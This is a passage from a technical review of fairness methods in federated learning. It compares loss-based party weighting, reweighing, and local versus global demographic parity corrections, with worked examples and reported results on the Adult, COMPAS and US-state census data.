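which multiplies party $k$'s influence on each training step by $F_k(w)^q$. With $q = 1$, a party with twice the loss has twice the influence. With $q = 0$ the objective is FedAvg's, and as $q$ grows it approaches the agnostic one. In the original tests, q-FFL reduced the variance of accuracy between devices by 45% on average without lowering average accuracy.

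*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable tradeoff. Accuracy fell on four data sets as $q$ rose from 0 to 10, and it fell further when the parties' data differed. The study combined q-FFL with privacy protections, some of which add noise that can lower accuracy, but accuracy also fell with encryption, which should hardly affect the model.

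A high loss does not always mean that the shared model neglects a party. The party's records may simply be hard to predict. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, therefore compare the shared model's loss at each party with the lowest loss that the party could achieve with a model of its own, $F_k^*$. They aim for equal loss gaps, $r_k = F_k(w) - F_k^*$. Their method, EAGLE, gives party $k$ the weight

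$$1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} (r_k - r_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a single number that sets the strength of the correction. The weight applies to the party's loss during local training, and the server then averages all models equally. If three parties have loss gaps of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, their weights are 1.9, 0.7 and 0.4 with $\lambda = 1$, but 2.8, 0.4 and −0.2 with $\lambda = 2$. As with FairGrad, a weight can become negative. EAGLE rescales the weights to keep training stable, but it preserves their signs.

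An example from *Agnostic Federated Learning* shows how much the choice of objective matters. Two parties of equal size have records with identical inputs, so the model must give every record the same probability of "yes". All of Party A's labels are "yes", and half of Party B's are. With its own model, Party A could reach a loss of zero, but Party B could not get below 0.69.

| Objective | Probability of "yes" | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss gap at A | Loss gap at B |
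|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The agnostic objective gives Party B its best possible model and Party A one that is no more accurate than random guessing. Equalizing the loss gaps moves the model in the opposite direction, because FedAvg already leaves Party A with a larger gap than Party B. Both approaches are reasonable. If B's patients are harder to diagnose, someone who cares about the worst-off patients may prefer the agnostic model, while a hospital deciding whether to join will look at its own loss gap.

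Making loss gaps more equal can also involve levelling down. Erraji and colleagues divided DirtyMNIST, a set of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, among five parties. With $\lambda = 0.3$, EAGLE raised accuracy from FedAvg's 0.889 to 0.897 and slightly improved the worst party's result. With $\lambda = 5$, it reduced the variance of the loss gaps from 0.081 to 0.006, but accuracy fell to 0.814 and every party had a higher loss than with its own model. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, $\lambda = 1$ lowered the worst loss gap from 0.106 to 0.073, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

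EAGLE also needs a good estimate of each party's lowest achievable loss. To get it, Erraji and colleagues have each party train its own model and measure the loss on held-out records. A party with few records may get a poor estimate, and any error directly changes its weight.

### When equal results for parties help a group

The agnostic objective protects demographic groups if each party consists of a single group. *Agnostic Federated Learning* notes that even then, the objective does not correct bias in the data, such as unfairly low salaries for women.

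Real parties usually hold records of both women and men. Each of these cases has two parties of equal size, with women making up half of all records, and uses q-FFL with $q = 1$ and the error rate as the loss.

| | Groups concentrated, more errors on women | Groups evenly mixed, more errors on women | Groups concentrated, more errors on men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, women and men | 30% and 10% | 30% and 10% | 14% and 21% |
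| Share of women, Party 1 and Party 2 | 10% and 90% | 50% and 50% | 10% and 90% |
| Error rate, Party 1 and Party 2 | 12% and 28% | 20% and 20% | 20.3% and 14.7% |
| New party weights | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| Women's share of the total weight | 66% | 50% | 44% |

When women and men are concentrated in different parties and the model makes more errors on women, the mostly female party has the higher loss. Giving that party more weight raises women's share of the total weight from 50% to 66%, so the next model should make fewer errors on them. The method doesn't require data on anyone's sex.

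When the groups are evenly mixed across parties, the model is just as bad for women, but both parties have the same error rate, so their weights stay equal. Papadaki and colleagues' result implies that no other party weights would help. FairFed has the same limit, because when parties are alike, their local gaps all match the global gap and FairFed keeps FedAvg's weights. Ezzeldin and colleagues accordingly found that FairFed had little benefit over local debiasing alone when they divided the records evenly, except with FairBatch.

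The last case uses the error rates from the invented income test in the first section. In that test, the model misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men but makes fewer errors on women overall. Loss-based weights therefore favour the mostly male party, and women's share falls to 44%. Making parties more equal could thus widen the gap in true positive rates on the Income-Sex task.

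If men's incomes are harder to predict, loss gaps would avoid this mistake, because the mostly male party's own model would also have a high loss. But loss gaps still combine errors on high earners with errors on everyone else, so a party with few high-earning women can have a small loss gap even when the model misses most of those women.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tried to use FairFed both to even out accuracy between parties and to narrow the gap between groups. They based most of each party's distance, which is used to set its weight, on accuracy and the rest on the gap between groups. In their most uneven division of the Adult dataset, the standard deviation of accuracy between parties fell only from 0.064 to 0.062, while the equal opportunity difference moved further from zero, from −0.017 to −0.058.

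## Fairness across all records and fairness within each party

FairFed sets its weights by comparing each party's gap with the gap across the whole federation. These gaps can differ widely. A model can treat women and men alike at every party and still favour men overall. It can also favour one sex at every party even when there is no overall gap.

Let $C$ be the party that holds a person's record, and let $m$ and $w$ stand for men and women. The global gap $\Delta$ is the demographic parity gap on all parties' records together. The local gap at party $k$ compares only the people there:

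$$\Delta_k = \left|\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=m, C=k) - \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=w, C=k)\right|.$$

A model is globally fair if $\Delta = 0$ and locally fair if $\Delta_k = 0$ at every party. The other measures also have global and local versions. Some studies report the average local gap and others report the largest. The average can be small even if the model is very unfair at one party.

### What local and global weights leave behind

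Parties A and B from the section on record weights show both kinds of mismatch. Party A has 600 men and 400 women, and Party B has 200 men and 800 women. The table gives the share of high earners in the training labels before and after reweighing.

| | A: women | A: men | B: women | B: men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 15% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 21.7% | 36.3% |
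| Local weights | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| Global weights | 19% | 31% | 31% | 18% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Local weights balance each party but leave a gap of 2.1 percentage points in the pooled labels. Global weights balance the pooled labels, but Party A still favours men by 11 points, and Party B, which had no gap before, now favours women by 13 points.

The reason is that women and men are spread differently over the parties. Let $m_k$ be the share of all men who are at party $k$ and $w_k$ the share of all women. If $r_k^m$ and $r_k^w$ are the rates of "yes" for men and women there, the global difference is

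$$\sum_k m_k\,(r_k^m - r_k^w) + \sum_k (m_k - w_k)\, r_k^w.$$

The first sum is an average of the local differences. The second depends on how men and women are distributed across the parties, and it can be large even when every local difference is zero. Party A has 75% of all men but only 33% of all women. With local weights, high earners make up 30% of Party A and 25% of Party B, so the second sum is (0.75 − 0.33) × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.021.

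Wang and colleagues give a starker example with two university departments. One admits 20% of its applicants and the other 80%, and each admits women and men at the same rate. But 90 of the 100 women apply to the stricter department and 90 of the 100 men to the other, so 26% of women and 74% of men get in overall. They prove that a model can be fair locally or globally and still have a gap of any size at the other level.

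*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) splits unfairness, measured by how much a prediction reveals about a person's sex, into three parts that explain both mismatches. "Unique" disparity appears in both the global and the local measure, as when a model approves only men at every bank. "Redundant" disparity appears only in the global measure, as in the university example. "Masked" disparity appears only in the local measure. For example, suppose two banks are the same size and have the same mix of customers. If one approves only men and the other only women, approval rates for men and women are equal overall, although each bank's decisions depend entirely on sex. No local correction can remove redundant disparity, and a globally fair model may still have any amount of masked disparity.

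### Who is affected by which gap

A person who applies to one bank is affected by the gap between women and men at that bank. If predictions followed the globally weighted labels, a woman at Party A would have a 19% chance of a "yes" and a man a 31% chance, and it would not help her that Party B favours women. Hamman and Dutta argue for local fairness on the same grounds, since parties use the model locally. Zhang and colleagues, who consider a network of hospitals, add that each hospital may have its own legal duties.

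A regulator has reason to check fairness across all lenders combined, because if most women bank with lenders that approve few people, every lender can pass its own check while women as a group receive fewer loans. Whether that is unfair depends on why the lenders differ. The stricter university department may simply have fewer places, and the global gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is harmless or unfair. A regulator who looked only at totals would also miss masked disparity and would hardly notice a large gap at a small bank.

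Local gaps are harder to measure, though. If a party has records for 400 women and 600 men, and approval rates are about 30%, the demographic parity gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. So a small party often can't tell a fair model from a slightly unfair one.

### When local fairness is enough

Wang and colleagues' bound on the global gap uses a number for how much the parties' mixes differ. For demographic parity, it compares the ratio of women to men at each party with the ratio in the whole federation:

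$$\beta = \max_k \left| \frac{\text{women per man at party } k}{\text{women per man overall}} - 1 \right|$$

If no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$. This follows from the decomposition above, because $\alpha$ bounds the first sum and $\beta$ bounds the second. For equal opportunity, the ratio is between high-earning women and high-earning men. The theorem does not cover measures that compare people with the same *prediction*, because the model then determines who is compared.

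The bound is useful only when the parties are very similar. If two equally large parties are 55% and 45% women, $\beta$ is 0.22. For a model whose local gaps are at most 0.02, the theorem then limits the global gap to 0.24, while the decomposition limits it to 0.12. Parties A and B have 0.67 and 4 women per man, against 1.5 overall, so $\beta$ is 1.67. No gap can exceed 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative here. The decomposition still limits a locally fair model's global gap to 0.42, which a model would reach only by approving everyone at one party and nobody at the other.

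Inferring fairness within each party from fairness across all records requires an even stronger condition, that the model stays fair across all records whatever the parties' relative sizes. Wang and colleagues show that this holds only if women and men have the same rate of "yes" at every party. A federation that is fair across all records today can therefore stop being so when one party grows or leaves.

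FedGFT penalizes the global gap directly. Each party adds to its loss a penalty on its contribution to that gap, and the contributions sum exactly to the global gap. Its developers tested it on COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute and ten parties whose data differed moderately. The global demographic parity gap was 5.0 points with FedAvg, 4.1 with local reweighing, 3.9 with FairFed and 0.9 with FedGFT, and accuracy was between 64.3% and 65.3% for all four. These gaps are all global, so a party that joined to benefit its own customers would still have to check the gap among them.

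### Is joint training necessary?

A party could also avoid federated training altogether, train a fair model at home and share it once. Zeng and colleagues, who developed FedFB, compare three procedures by the smallest global demographic parity gap that each can reach:

- **Ensemble.** Each party trains its own model with a limit on its own gap. The combined model averages the models' probabilities of answering "yes".
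- **Locally fair training with averaging.** The parties train one shared model with FedAvg, and each limits the gap on its own records.
- **Centralized fair training.** One model learns from the pooled records, with a limit on the global gap.

They argue that the ensemble is worse than averaging, and averaging worse than centralized training. Their argument that an ensemble cannot always be fair rests on these premises:

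1. The parties have equally many records and the same share of women.
2. Each person has a single numerical feature, and the chance of a positive label rises with it in the same way for everyone.
3. Each party knows its true distribution, so small samples cause no errors.
4. The model may use the sensitive attribute. The most accurate model under a fairness limit then has one threshold for each group.
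5. Without a limit, the most accurate rule favours one group at the first party and the other group at the second.
6. However strict the local limits are, the ensemble still favours the group that the unlimited rule favours overall.

Under these conditions, the ensemble's gap stays above some positive number whatever limits the parties choose. Premises 5 and 6 require the parties to be very different. Zeng and colleagues show that both premises can hold when the feature varies far more at one party than at the other.

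In one example, the feature at Party 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70 in both groups. At Party 2, the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, and the mean is 3 in the first group and −1 in the second. A positive label is more likely than not when the feature is above 0, so Party 1 uses 0 as its threshold. That gives "yes" to half of each group, so Party 1 has no gap to correct. At Party 2, the same threshold would give "yes" to 99.9% of the first group and 16% of the second. Party 2's own fair model uses a threshold of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, which gives "yes" to 84% of each.

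In the ensemble, Party 1's model has half the influence, and Party 2 has half the people. About a quarter of the 84-point gap therefore remains, which is the 0.21 that Zeng and colleagues report. Party 1 can't reduce it by setting a stricter limit, because its gap at home is already zero. (Strictly, the example is just outside premise 5, since Party 1 favours neither group, but a direct calculation still gives a gap of about 0.20.)

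A single shared model avoids the problem. Both parties have the same share of each group, so the second sum in the decomposition is zero, and a model that is fair at both parties is fair overall.

Zeng and colleagues' claim that centralized training does even better requires parties with different shares of women. A locally fair model may then predict "yes" more often at the mostly male party, as in the university example, while centralized training limits the global gap directly. They prove only that this happens for some distributions.

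The two halves of the ordering are therefore proved under conditions that cannot both hold, so there is no proof of the full ordering for any single case. Zeng and colleagues instead give numerical examples in which the full ordering appears and the differences grow as the parties' shares diverge. The theory also doesn't cover accuracy, and it compares procedures only by the global gap, which centralized training targets.

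Their experiments support only half of the ordering. These are global demographic parity gaps, averaged over five runs with a small neural network:

| | Synthetic data | Adult | COMPAS | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.406 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.026 |
| Ensemble | 0.248 | 0.034 | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| Locally fair training with averaging | 0.305 | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| FedFB | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
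| Centralized fair training | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.000 |

Centralized training has the smallest gap on all four data sets, though it ties on the bank data. The ensemble has a smaller gap than averaging on three of the four. The difference is large on Adult, where the ensemble is also more accurate (82.5% against 80.1%). The theory assumes that averaging finds the best shared model that satisfies every party's limit, but this isn't guaranteed with real networks, and Zeng and colleagues note that an average of fair models may not be fair. The ensemble is worth trying for a party that wants a simple, private option.

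### Adjusting predictions after training

*GLOCALFAIR* (2024) proposed reducing fairness gaps both across all records and within each party during training, because correcting one may leave the other in place. Several methods from 2025 let the user set a limit for each gap. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies the minimum accuracy that must be lost to meet such limits and derives a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions.

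Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, also leave the trained model alone and change only the threshold for "yes". Let $\hat\eta$ be the model's predicted probability of a high income, and let $a$ be +1 for men and −1 for women. For demographic parity, their rule amounts to answering "yes" when

$$\hat\eta \;\geq\; \frac12 + a\left(\frac{\lambda}{2P(a)} + \frac{\mu_k}{2P(a,k)}\right).$$

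$P(a)$ is the group's share of all people, and $P(a,k)$ is the share of all people who are in the group and at party $k$. All parties use the same $\lambda$ to correct the global gap, and each party uses its own $\mu_k$ to correct its local gap. At Parties A and B, $\lambda = 0.04$ raises the threshold for men to 0.55 and lowers it for women to 0.47. If Party A also sets $\mu_A = 0.03$, its thresholds become 0.60 for men and 0.39 for women, and Party B's stay the same.

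If the predicted probabilities are right, using a threshold of 0.39 for women gives the same decisions as reweighting the records so that each high-earning woman counts about 1.55 times as much as each other woman. Reweighting can lose its effect when a network memorizes its training records, but a threshold doesn't have this problem.

The parties find these numbers using records kept out of training. Each party adjusts its own $\mu_k$ and sends the server only its suggested change to $\lambda$. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the results settled within ten rounds.

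FedFACT, by mostly the same team, has a version of this kind as well as the training method described earlier. Its theorem states that the adjusted classifier makes the fewest errors of any classifier that meets all the limits, provided the predicted probabilities are the true ones and the limits are achievable. A real model only estimates those probabilities, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

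In FedFACT's training version, each party's predictions come from a mixture of the shared model and the party's own model, and the mixture shifts towards whichever has the lower loss on the party's records. This version doesn't require a person's sex to make a prediction. LoGoFair and FedFACT's other version do, because they apply different thresholds to women and men, which some rules may forbid.

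Both studies compared their methods with FairFed, FedFB and FCFL on the Adult dataset, divided among five parties with very different shares of each group. FCFL is a 2021 method that targets local gaps. The local gap is the largest gap at any party.

| | LoGoFair study: accuracy | Local gap | Global gap | FedFACT study: accuracy | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.8% | 0.192 | 0.176 | 84.5% | 0.231 | 0.177 |
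| FairFed | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.096 | 80.7% | 0.143 | 0.098 |
| FedFB | 81.6% | 0.117 | 0.077 | 81.9% | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| FCFL | 81.7% | 0.083 | 0.148 | 81.9% | 0.146 | 0.085 |
| Duan and colleagues | – | – | – | 81.1% | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| LoGoFair | 82.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 | – | – | – |
| FedFACT, during training | – | – | – | 82.0% | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| FedFACT, after training | – | – | – | 82.7% | 0.027 | 0.013 |

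All the new methods have much smaller gaps of both kinds than FairFed and FedFB. LoGoFair and FedFACT are also slightly more accurate than both, while Duan and colleagues' method is less accurate than FedFB. The reduction in the gaps is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison is not quite even, because FairFed and FedFB produce one model for everyone, while the new methods may treat the parties differently. The studies report similar results for FairFed and FedFB, but this is weak confirmation because the research teams overlap. For FCFL, the two gaps are nearly reversed between studies, as if one study had swapped its two columns.

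The limits also don't hold exactly for new people. Both studies set them at 0.01, but the largest local gap was 0.049 with LoGoFair and 0.027 to 0.040 with FedFACT. With both limits set to zero, LoGoFair's global gap fell to 0.004, but its largest local gap was still 0.044. This is consistent with small samples affecting local gaps more than global ones.

With only a global limit, LoGoFair had a global gap of 0.018 and a local gap of 0.089 on Adult. With only a local limit, the global gap was 0.047 and the local gap was 0.037. With both limits, each gap was close to the lower of its two earlier values, and accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower. Models trained on Adult probably favour men at most parties, so the same correction reduces both gaps.

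FedFACT's accuracy advantage is less consistent in other tests. When the FedFACT study varied the link between the sensitive attribute and income across parties, FairFed was more accurate than either version of FedFACT (81.9% against 81.2% and 81.3%), though its global gap was about twenty times as large. On COMPAS with two parties, FedFACT's training version was 8.6 points less accurate than FedAvg, and the version that adjusts predictions was 2.4 points less accurate.

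### Different models for different parties

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, aim only at local fairness and argue that one shared model is the wrong tool for it. Suppose that income depends on people's features in the same way everywhere. Without a fairness requirement, the same model is then best for every party. With local demographic parity, the best model depends on which sex is in the majority. (The formula they give for the loss from sharing one model is always zero as printed, presumably through a misprint, but a small calculation makes the point.)

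Suppose Parties A and B have the same numbers of women and men as before, but 40% of men and 15% of women at both are high earners, and a model could identify them perfectly. To equalize approval rates, Party A must wrongly approve 100 women or wrongly reject 150 men. Party B must wrongly approve 200 women or wrongly reject 50 men. If each party uses its own model and takes the option with fewer mistakes, they make 150 mistakes in total, while the best single rule for both makes 200.

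In pFedFair, the parties train a shared model mainly for accuracy, and each party also trains its own model with a penalty on its local gap. A second penalty keeps the parameters of the party's model close to those of the shared model, so it still benefits from the other parties' data.

Lei and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with five parties. The majority sex at Party 1 differed from the majority sex across the federation. Their baselines did not include FairFed or FedFB, so the nearest comparison is with a shared FedAvg model trained with the same kind of fairness penalty. Their measure adds the gap in "yes" answers to the gap in "no" answers, so it is twice the demographic parity gap.

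| | Party 1: accuracy | Party 1: gap | Other parties: average accuracy | Other parties: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's own fair model | 81.9% | 0.037 | 85.4% | 0.030 |
| One shared fair model | 81.9% | 0.104 | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 0.031 | 86.7% | 0.023 |

With the shared fair model, Party 1 had the same accuracy as with its own model and a gap nearly three times as large. With pFedFair, it gained 2.8 points of accuracy and kept a small gap. The test set had only 3,000 records for all five parties, so the difference between gaps of 0.037 and 0.031 means little, but the shared model's gap was larger at every party.

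However, separate models can widen the global gap. In the example with 150 mistakes, Party A's model gives the favourable prediction to 40% of women and 40% of men, and Party B's model gives it to 15% of each. Neither party has a gap between its own women and men, but most men are at Party A and most women are at Party B, so 34% of men and 23% of women across the federation receive the favourable prediction. The single rule with 200 mistakes has no gap within either party or across the federation.

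## What reweighting does to the gap between women and men in income prediction

In the tests below, reweighting always left a smaller gap between women and men than FedAvg did, by 10% to 99%. Some of this variation comes from the methods, but probably more comes from differences in how researchers divided the records, how long they trained the models, which gap they measured and how they chose the settings.

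### Results on Adult

Ezzeldin and colleagues divided the Adult dataset among five parties. For each sex, they randomly drew each party's share of the records, and a setting called α controlled how uneven the shares were. At α = 0.1, one or two parties usually receive most of a group's records, while at α = 5,000 all parties receive nearly the same number. They trained a logistic regression and averaged the results over 20 runs.

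Zeng and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a small neural network over five runs, with two parties that held different data. They aimed for demographic parity, while Ezzeldin and colleagues aimed for equal opportunity. In the table, the five-party tests, at α = 0.1 and α = 5,000, are from the FairFed paper, and the two-party tests are from the FedFB paper.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference | Demographic parity gap |
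|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parties, very uneven | FedAvg | 0.835 | −0.174 | 0.176 |
| | Local reweighing | 0.834 | −0.065 | – |
| | Global reweighing | 0.834 | −0.030 | 0.123 |
| | FedFB | 0.825 | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| | FairFed with local reweighing | 0.830 | −0.017 | 0.116 |
| Five parties, even | FedAvg | 0.837 | −0.180 | 0.177 |
| | Local reweighing | 0.829 | 0.014 | – |
| | Global reweighing | 0.829 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
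| | FedFB | 0.832 | −0.012 | 0.156 |
| | FairFed with local reweighing | 0.829 | 0.013 | 0.108 |
| Two parties, small network | FedAvg | 0.829 | – | 0.153 |
| | Locally fair training with averaging | 0.801 | – | 0.123 |
| | FedFB | 0.804 | – | 0.028 |
| | Centralized fair training | 0.814 | – | 0.010 |
| Two parties, logistic regression | FedAvg | 0.837 | – | 0.144 |
| | Locally fair training with averaging | 0.828 | – | 0.098 |
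| | FedFB | 0.820 | – | 0.002 |
| | Centralized fair training | 0.800 | – | 0.016 |

The last column is not quite comparable between the two studies. Ezzeldin and colleagues compare women's share of favourable predictions with men's. In these tests, Zeng and colleagues compare each group's share with the whole population's and report the larger difference. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the larger difference is the one for women, and it is about two-thirds of the gap between women and men. FedAvg's 0.153 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.23, and FedFB's 0.028 to about 0.04.

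When all five parties had the same mix of people, local reweighing alone moved the equal opportunity difference from −0.180 to 0.014, and no other method did noticeably better. Local reweighing became less effective as the split became more uneven, with a difference of 0.017 at α = 0.5, −0.042 at 0.2 and −0.065 at 0.1. In the most uneven split, adding FairFed's party weights reduced the difference to −0.017, but about 70% of the total improvement came from reweighing, much as in the test on hospital staff. Global reweighing reached −0.030 with FedAvg's ordinary party weights.

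The leading methods are too close to rank. FairFed's equal opportunity difference is −0.017 and FedFB's is −0.019. Ezzeldin and colleagues report one division of the data with 36,177 training records, which is 80% of Adult's 45,222 complete records. That leaves about 9,000 for testing, of which about 330 belong to high-earning women, so the equal opportunity difference in a single run has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this error only if the runs use different test records.

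FairFed's lead over global reweighing is larger in the FairFed paper's text than in its table. For the most uneven split, the text gives improvements of 93% for FairFed and 73% for global reweighing, but the figures in the table work out to 90% and 83%.

The caption of the printed division says the records are divided by sex, but only 14% of them belong to the disadvantaged group. Women make up about a third of Adult, while about 14% of the people with complete records are not white, so the printed division is probably by race. The results fit a division by sex better, because FedAvg's demographic parity gap of about 0.18 is close to the 0.19 difference between the proportions of men and women who are high earners.

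The models that nearly satisfy equal opportunity still have large demographic parity gaps, which is unsurprising because more men than women are high earners. In the most uneven split, FairFed's gap is 0.116, about two-thirds of FedAvg's.

Zeng and colleagues' version of FedFB is designed for demographic parity and comes much closer to it, but loses more accuracy. With the small network, accuracy fell from 82.9% under FedAvg to 80.4%. A model that always predicts "no" is right about 76% of the time on Adult, so FedFB lost roughly a third of FedAvg's advantage over such a model.

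The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of model. With logistic regression, FedFB had a smaller gap and higher accuracy than centralized fair training, although centralized training should in theory be at least as good. With the small network, centralized training was better on both measures. Locally fair training with averaging was unstable with the network. Its gap of 0.123 had a standard deviation of 0.071 across runs, so it may be no better than FedAvg.

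### Results on US states

The first three rows below are from Chang and Shokri (2023), and the rest are from Yu and colleagues (2026). Both studies used the 51 census parties, trained a small neural network and averaged their results over five runs.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training records per party, 200 rounds | FedAvg | 0.785 | 0.198 | 0.217 |
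| | Local reweighing | 0.781 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| | Global reweighing | 0.781 | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Party sizes not stated, 100 rounds | FedAvg | 0.749 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| | Local reweighing | 0.739 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| | FairFed | 0.753 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| | FedFB | 0.742 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| | Random noise | 0.722 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| | EquFL, aimed at equalized odds | 0.708 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| | EquFL, aimed at demographic parity | 0.704 | 0.042 | 0.027 |

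In Chang and Shokri's test, global reweighing cut the equalized odds gap by 78% and the demographic parity gap by 61%, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Local reweighing did equally well. The reweighted shared model was also more accurate than the parties' standalone models (0.781 against 0.738) and had a much smaller equalized odds gap (0.044 against 0.146). But Chang and Shokri did not test standalone models trained on reweighted records, so a party might be able to get part of that advantage without joining the federation.

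Shrinking the parameters for sex in the finished model gave similar results. Reweighing probably works here in a similar way, by making sex less useful for predicting income during training.

Most of the remaining equalized odds gap may be measurement error. The reported figure is an average of 51 local gaps, each from 2,000 test records. Each gap is the larger of two absolute differences, so chance errors tend to push it up and do not cancel in the average. Suppose that a party's test records include 280 high-earning women and 460 high-earning men, and that the model has a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.15 for both sexes. The measured differences in these rates then have standard errors of about $\sigma_1 = 0.035$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.020$. The expected gap for this perfectly fair model is

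$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2} \approx 0.03.$$

A result of 0.044 is therefore close to the smallest value this test could show. The remaining demographic parity gap of about 0.08 is too large to explain this way.

### How EquFL works and what it achieves

Yu and colleagues' own method, EquFL, leaves all the weights alone and adds a correction at the server.

1. During the first half of training, the server runs FedAvg as usual and saves the shared models.
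2. It then creates 1,000 artificial records, including sex and income. To do this, it repeatedly picks two of the saved models, trains the earlier one on the artificial records for a few steps, and adjusts the records so that the result moves closer to the later model.
3. In every later round, the server calculates which change to the parameters would reduce unfairness on the artificial records, and adds it to the parties' average update.

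If $\bar g_t$ is the average of the parties' gradients, $g_0$ is the gradient of the unfairness penalty and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(\bar g_t + \gamma g_0).$$

Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ in their experiments. The server acts rather like an extra party whose only objective is fairness, and the real parties don't have to change their training.

For equalized odds, the penalty compares women's and men's average losses among people with the same true label, which is a reasonable substitute for comparing error rates. For demographic parity, it compares the average losses of all women and all men, which is closer to measuring equal accuracy than demographic parity. In the first section's invented test, the model makes more errors on men, so this penalty would treat men as the disadvantaged group even though they receive far more favourable predictions.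 EquFL nevertheless cut the demographic parity gap from 0.093 to 0.027, and it isn't clear why.

The method's two theorems are also in tension. Under one, EquFL converges to the same optimal model as FedAvg. Under the other, each corrected step leaves a lower unfairness penalty than the same step without the correction. Both assume that the loss is strongly convex, so there is only one optimal model. If EquFL converges to that model, it ends up with the same gap as FedAvg, and the fairness benefit exists only before convergence. The theorems let $\gamma$ shrink towards zero, whereas the experiments keep it at 1. This may preserve the fairness benefit, but the proof that accuracy is unaffected no longer applies.

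In Yu and colleagues' income test, EquFL had the smallest gaps, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than FedAvg when aimed at equalized odds and 4.5 points less accurate when aimed at demographic parity. Relative to FedAvg, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Reweighing and 0.7 with FedFB, and rose by 0.4 with FairFed.

A more serious problem is that adding random noise reduced the equalized odds gap by 27%, more than reweighing (21%) or FairFed (20%). In this baseline, the server adds a random number between −2 and 2 to each parameter's average update, so the correction contains no information about women, men or income. A second baseline, which drew the noise from a normal distribution, widened the gap to 0.066.

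The results for the two kinds of noise therefore differed by 0.022, while reweighing changed the gap by only 0.013. Noise may narrow a gap by making the model worse, or the results may vary more between runs than Yu and colleagues suggest, since they omit the variation because they consider it minimal. In either case, we can't tell from this test whether reweighing or FairFed reduced the gap because of how it works.

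The paper also appears to contain two errors in reporting these results. The text gives EquFL's improvements on the income task as 45.1% and 71.5% with race as the sensitive attribute, but the table gives those figures for sex and much smaller ones for race. Another table gives a demographic parity gap of 0.7122 for the version of EquFL designed to make positive predictions equally reliable for both sexes. This version's accuracy is also 0.7122, so someone probably copied it into the wrong cell.

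### Smaller gaps in employment and health insurance

Yu and colleagues ran the same comparison for predicting employment and public health insurance. The columns below use their task names, which they probably swapped. Each EquFL gap comes from whichever of its two versions targets that gap.

| | Employment: accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Health: accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
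|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.710 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.824 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| Local reweighing | 0.701 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.811 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| FairFed | 0.604 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.820 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| FedFB | 0.700 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.802 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| EquFL | 0.705–0.706 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.817 | 0.047 | 0.026 |

FedAvg's gaps are already small here, and every method changes the equalized odds gap by less than 0.01. Reweighing and FedFB each lower accuracy by about one to two points. On the task labelled employment, FairFed more than doubles the demographic parity gap and lowers accuracy by over ten points. When all the gaps are this small, the differences that determine FairFed's weights may be mostly due to chance.

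The percentages in the paper make the changes look more important than they are. EquFL's 22.6% improvement in equalized odds on the employment task is a change of 0.006. A party in a similar position may reasonably decide that plain FedAvg is good enough, provided it has measured the gap on enough people.

### Why the two tests on states disagree

Local reweighing reduced the equalized odds gap on income by 77% in Chang and Shokri's test and by 21% in Yu and colleagues'. The gaps after reweighing were almost the same in both studies: 0.045 and 0.048 for equalized odds, and 0.080 and 0.079 for demographic parity. The reductions differ because the equalized odds gap under FedAvg, without reweighing, was about three times as large in Chang and Shokri's test.

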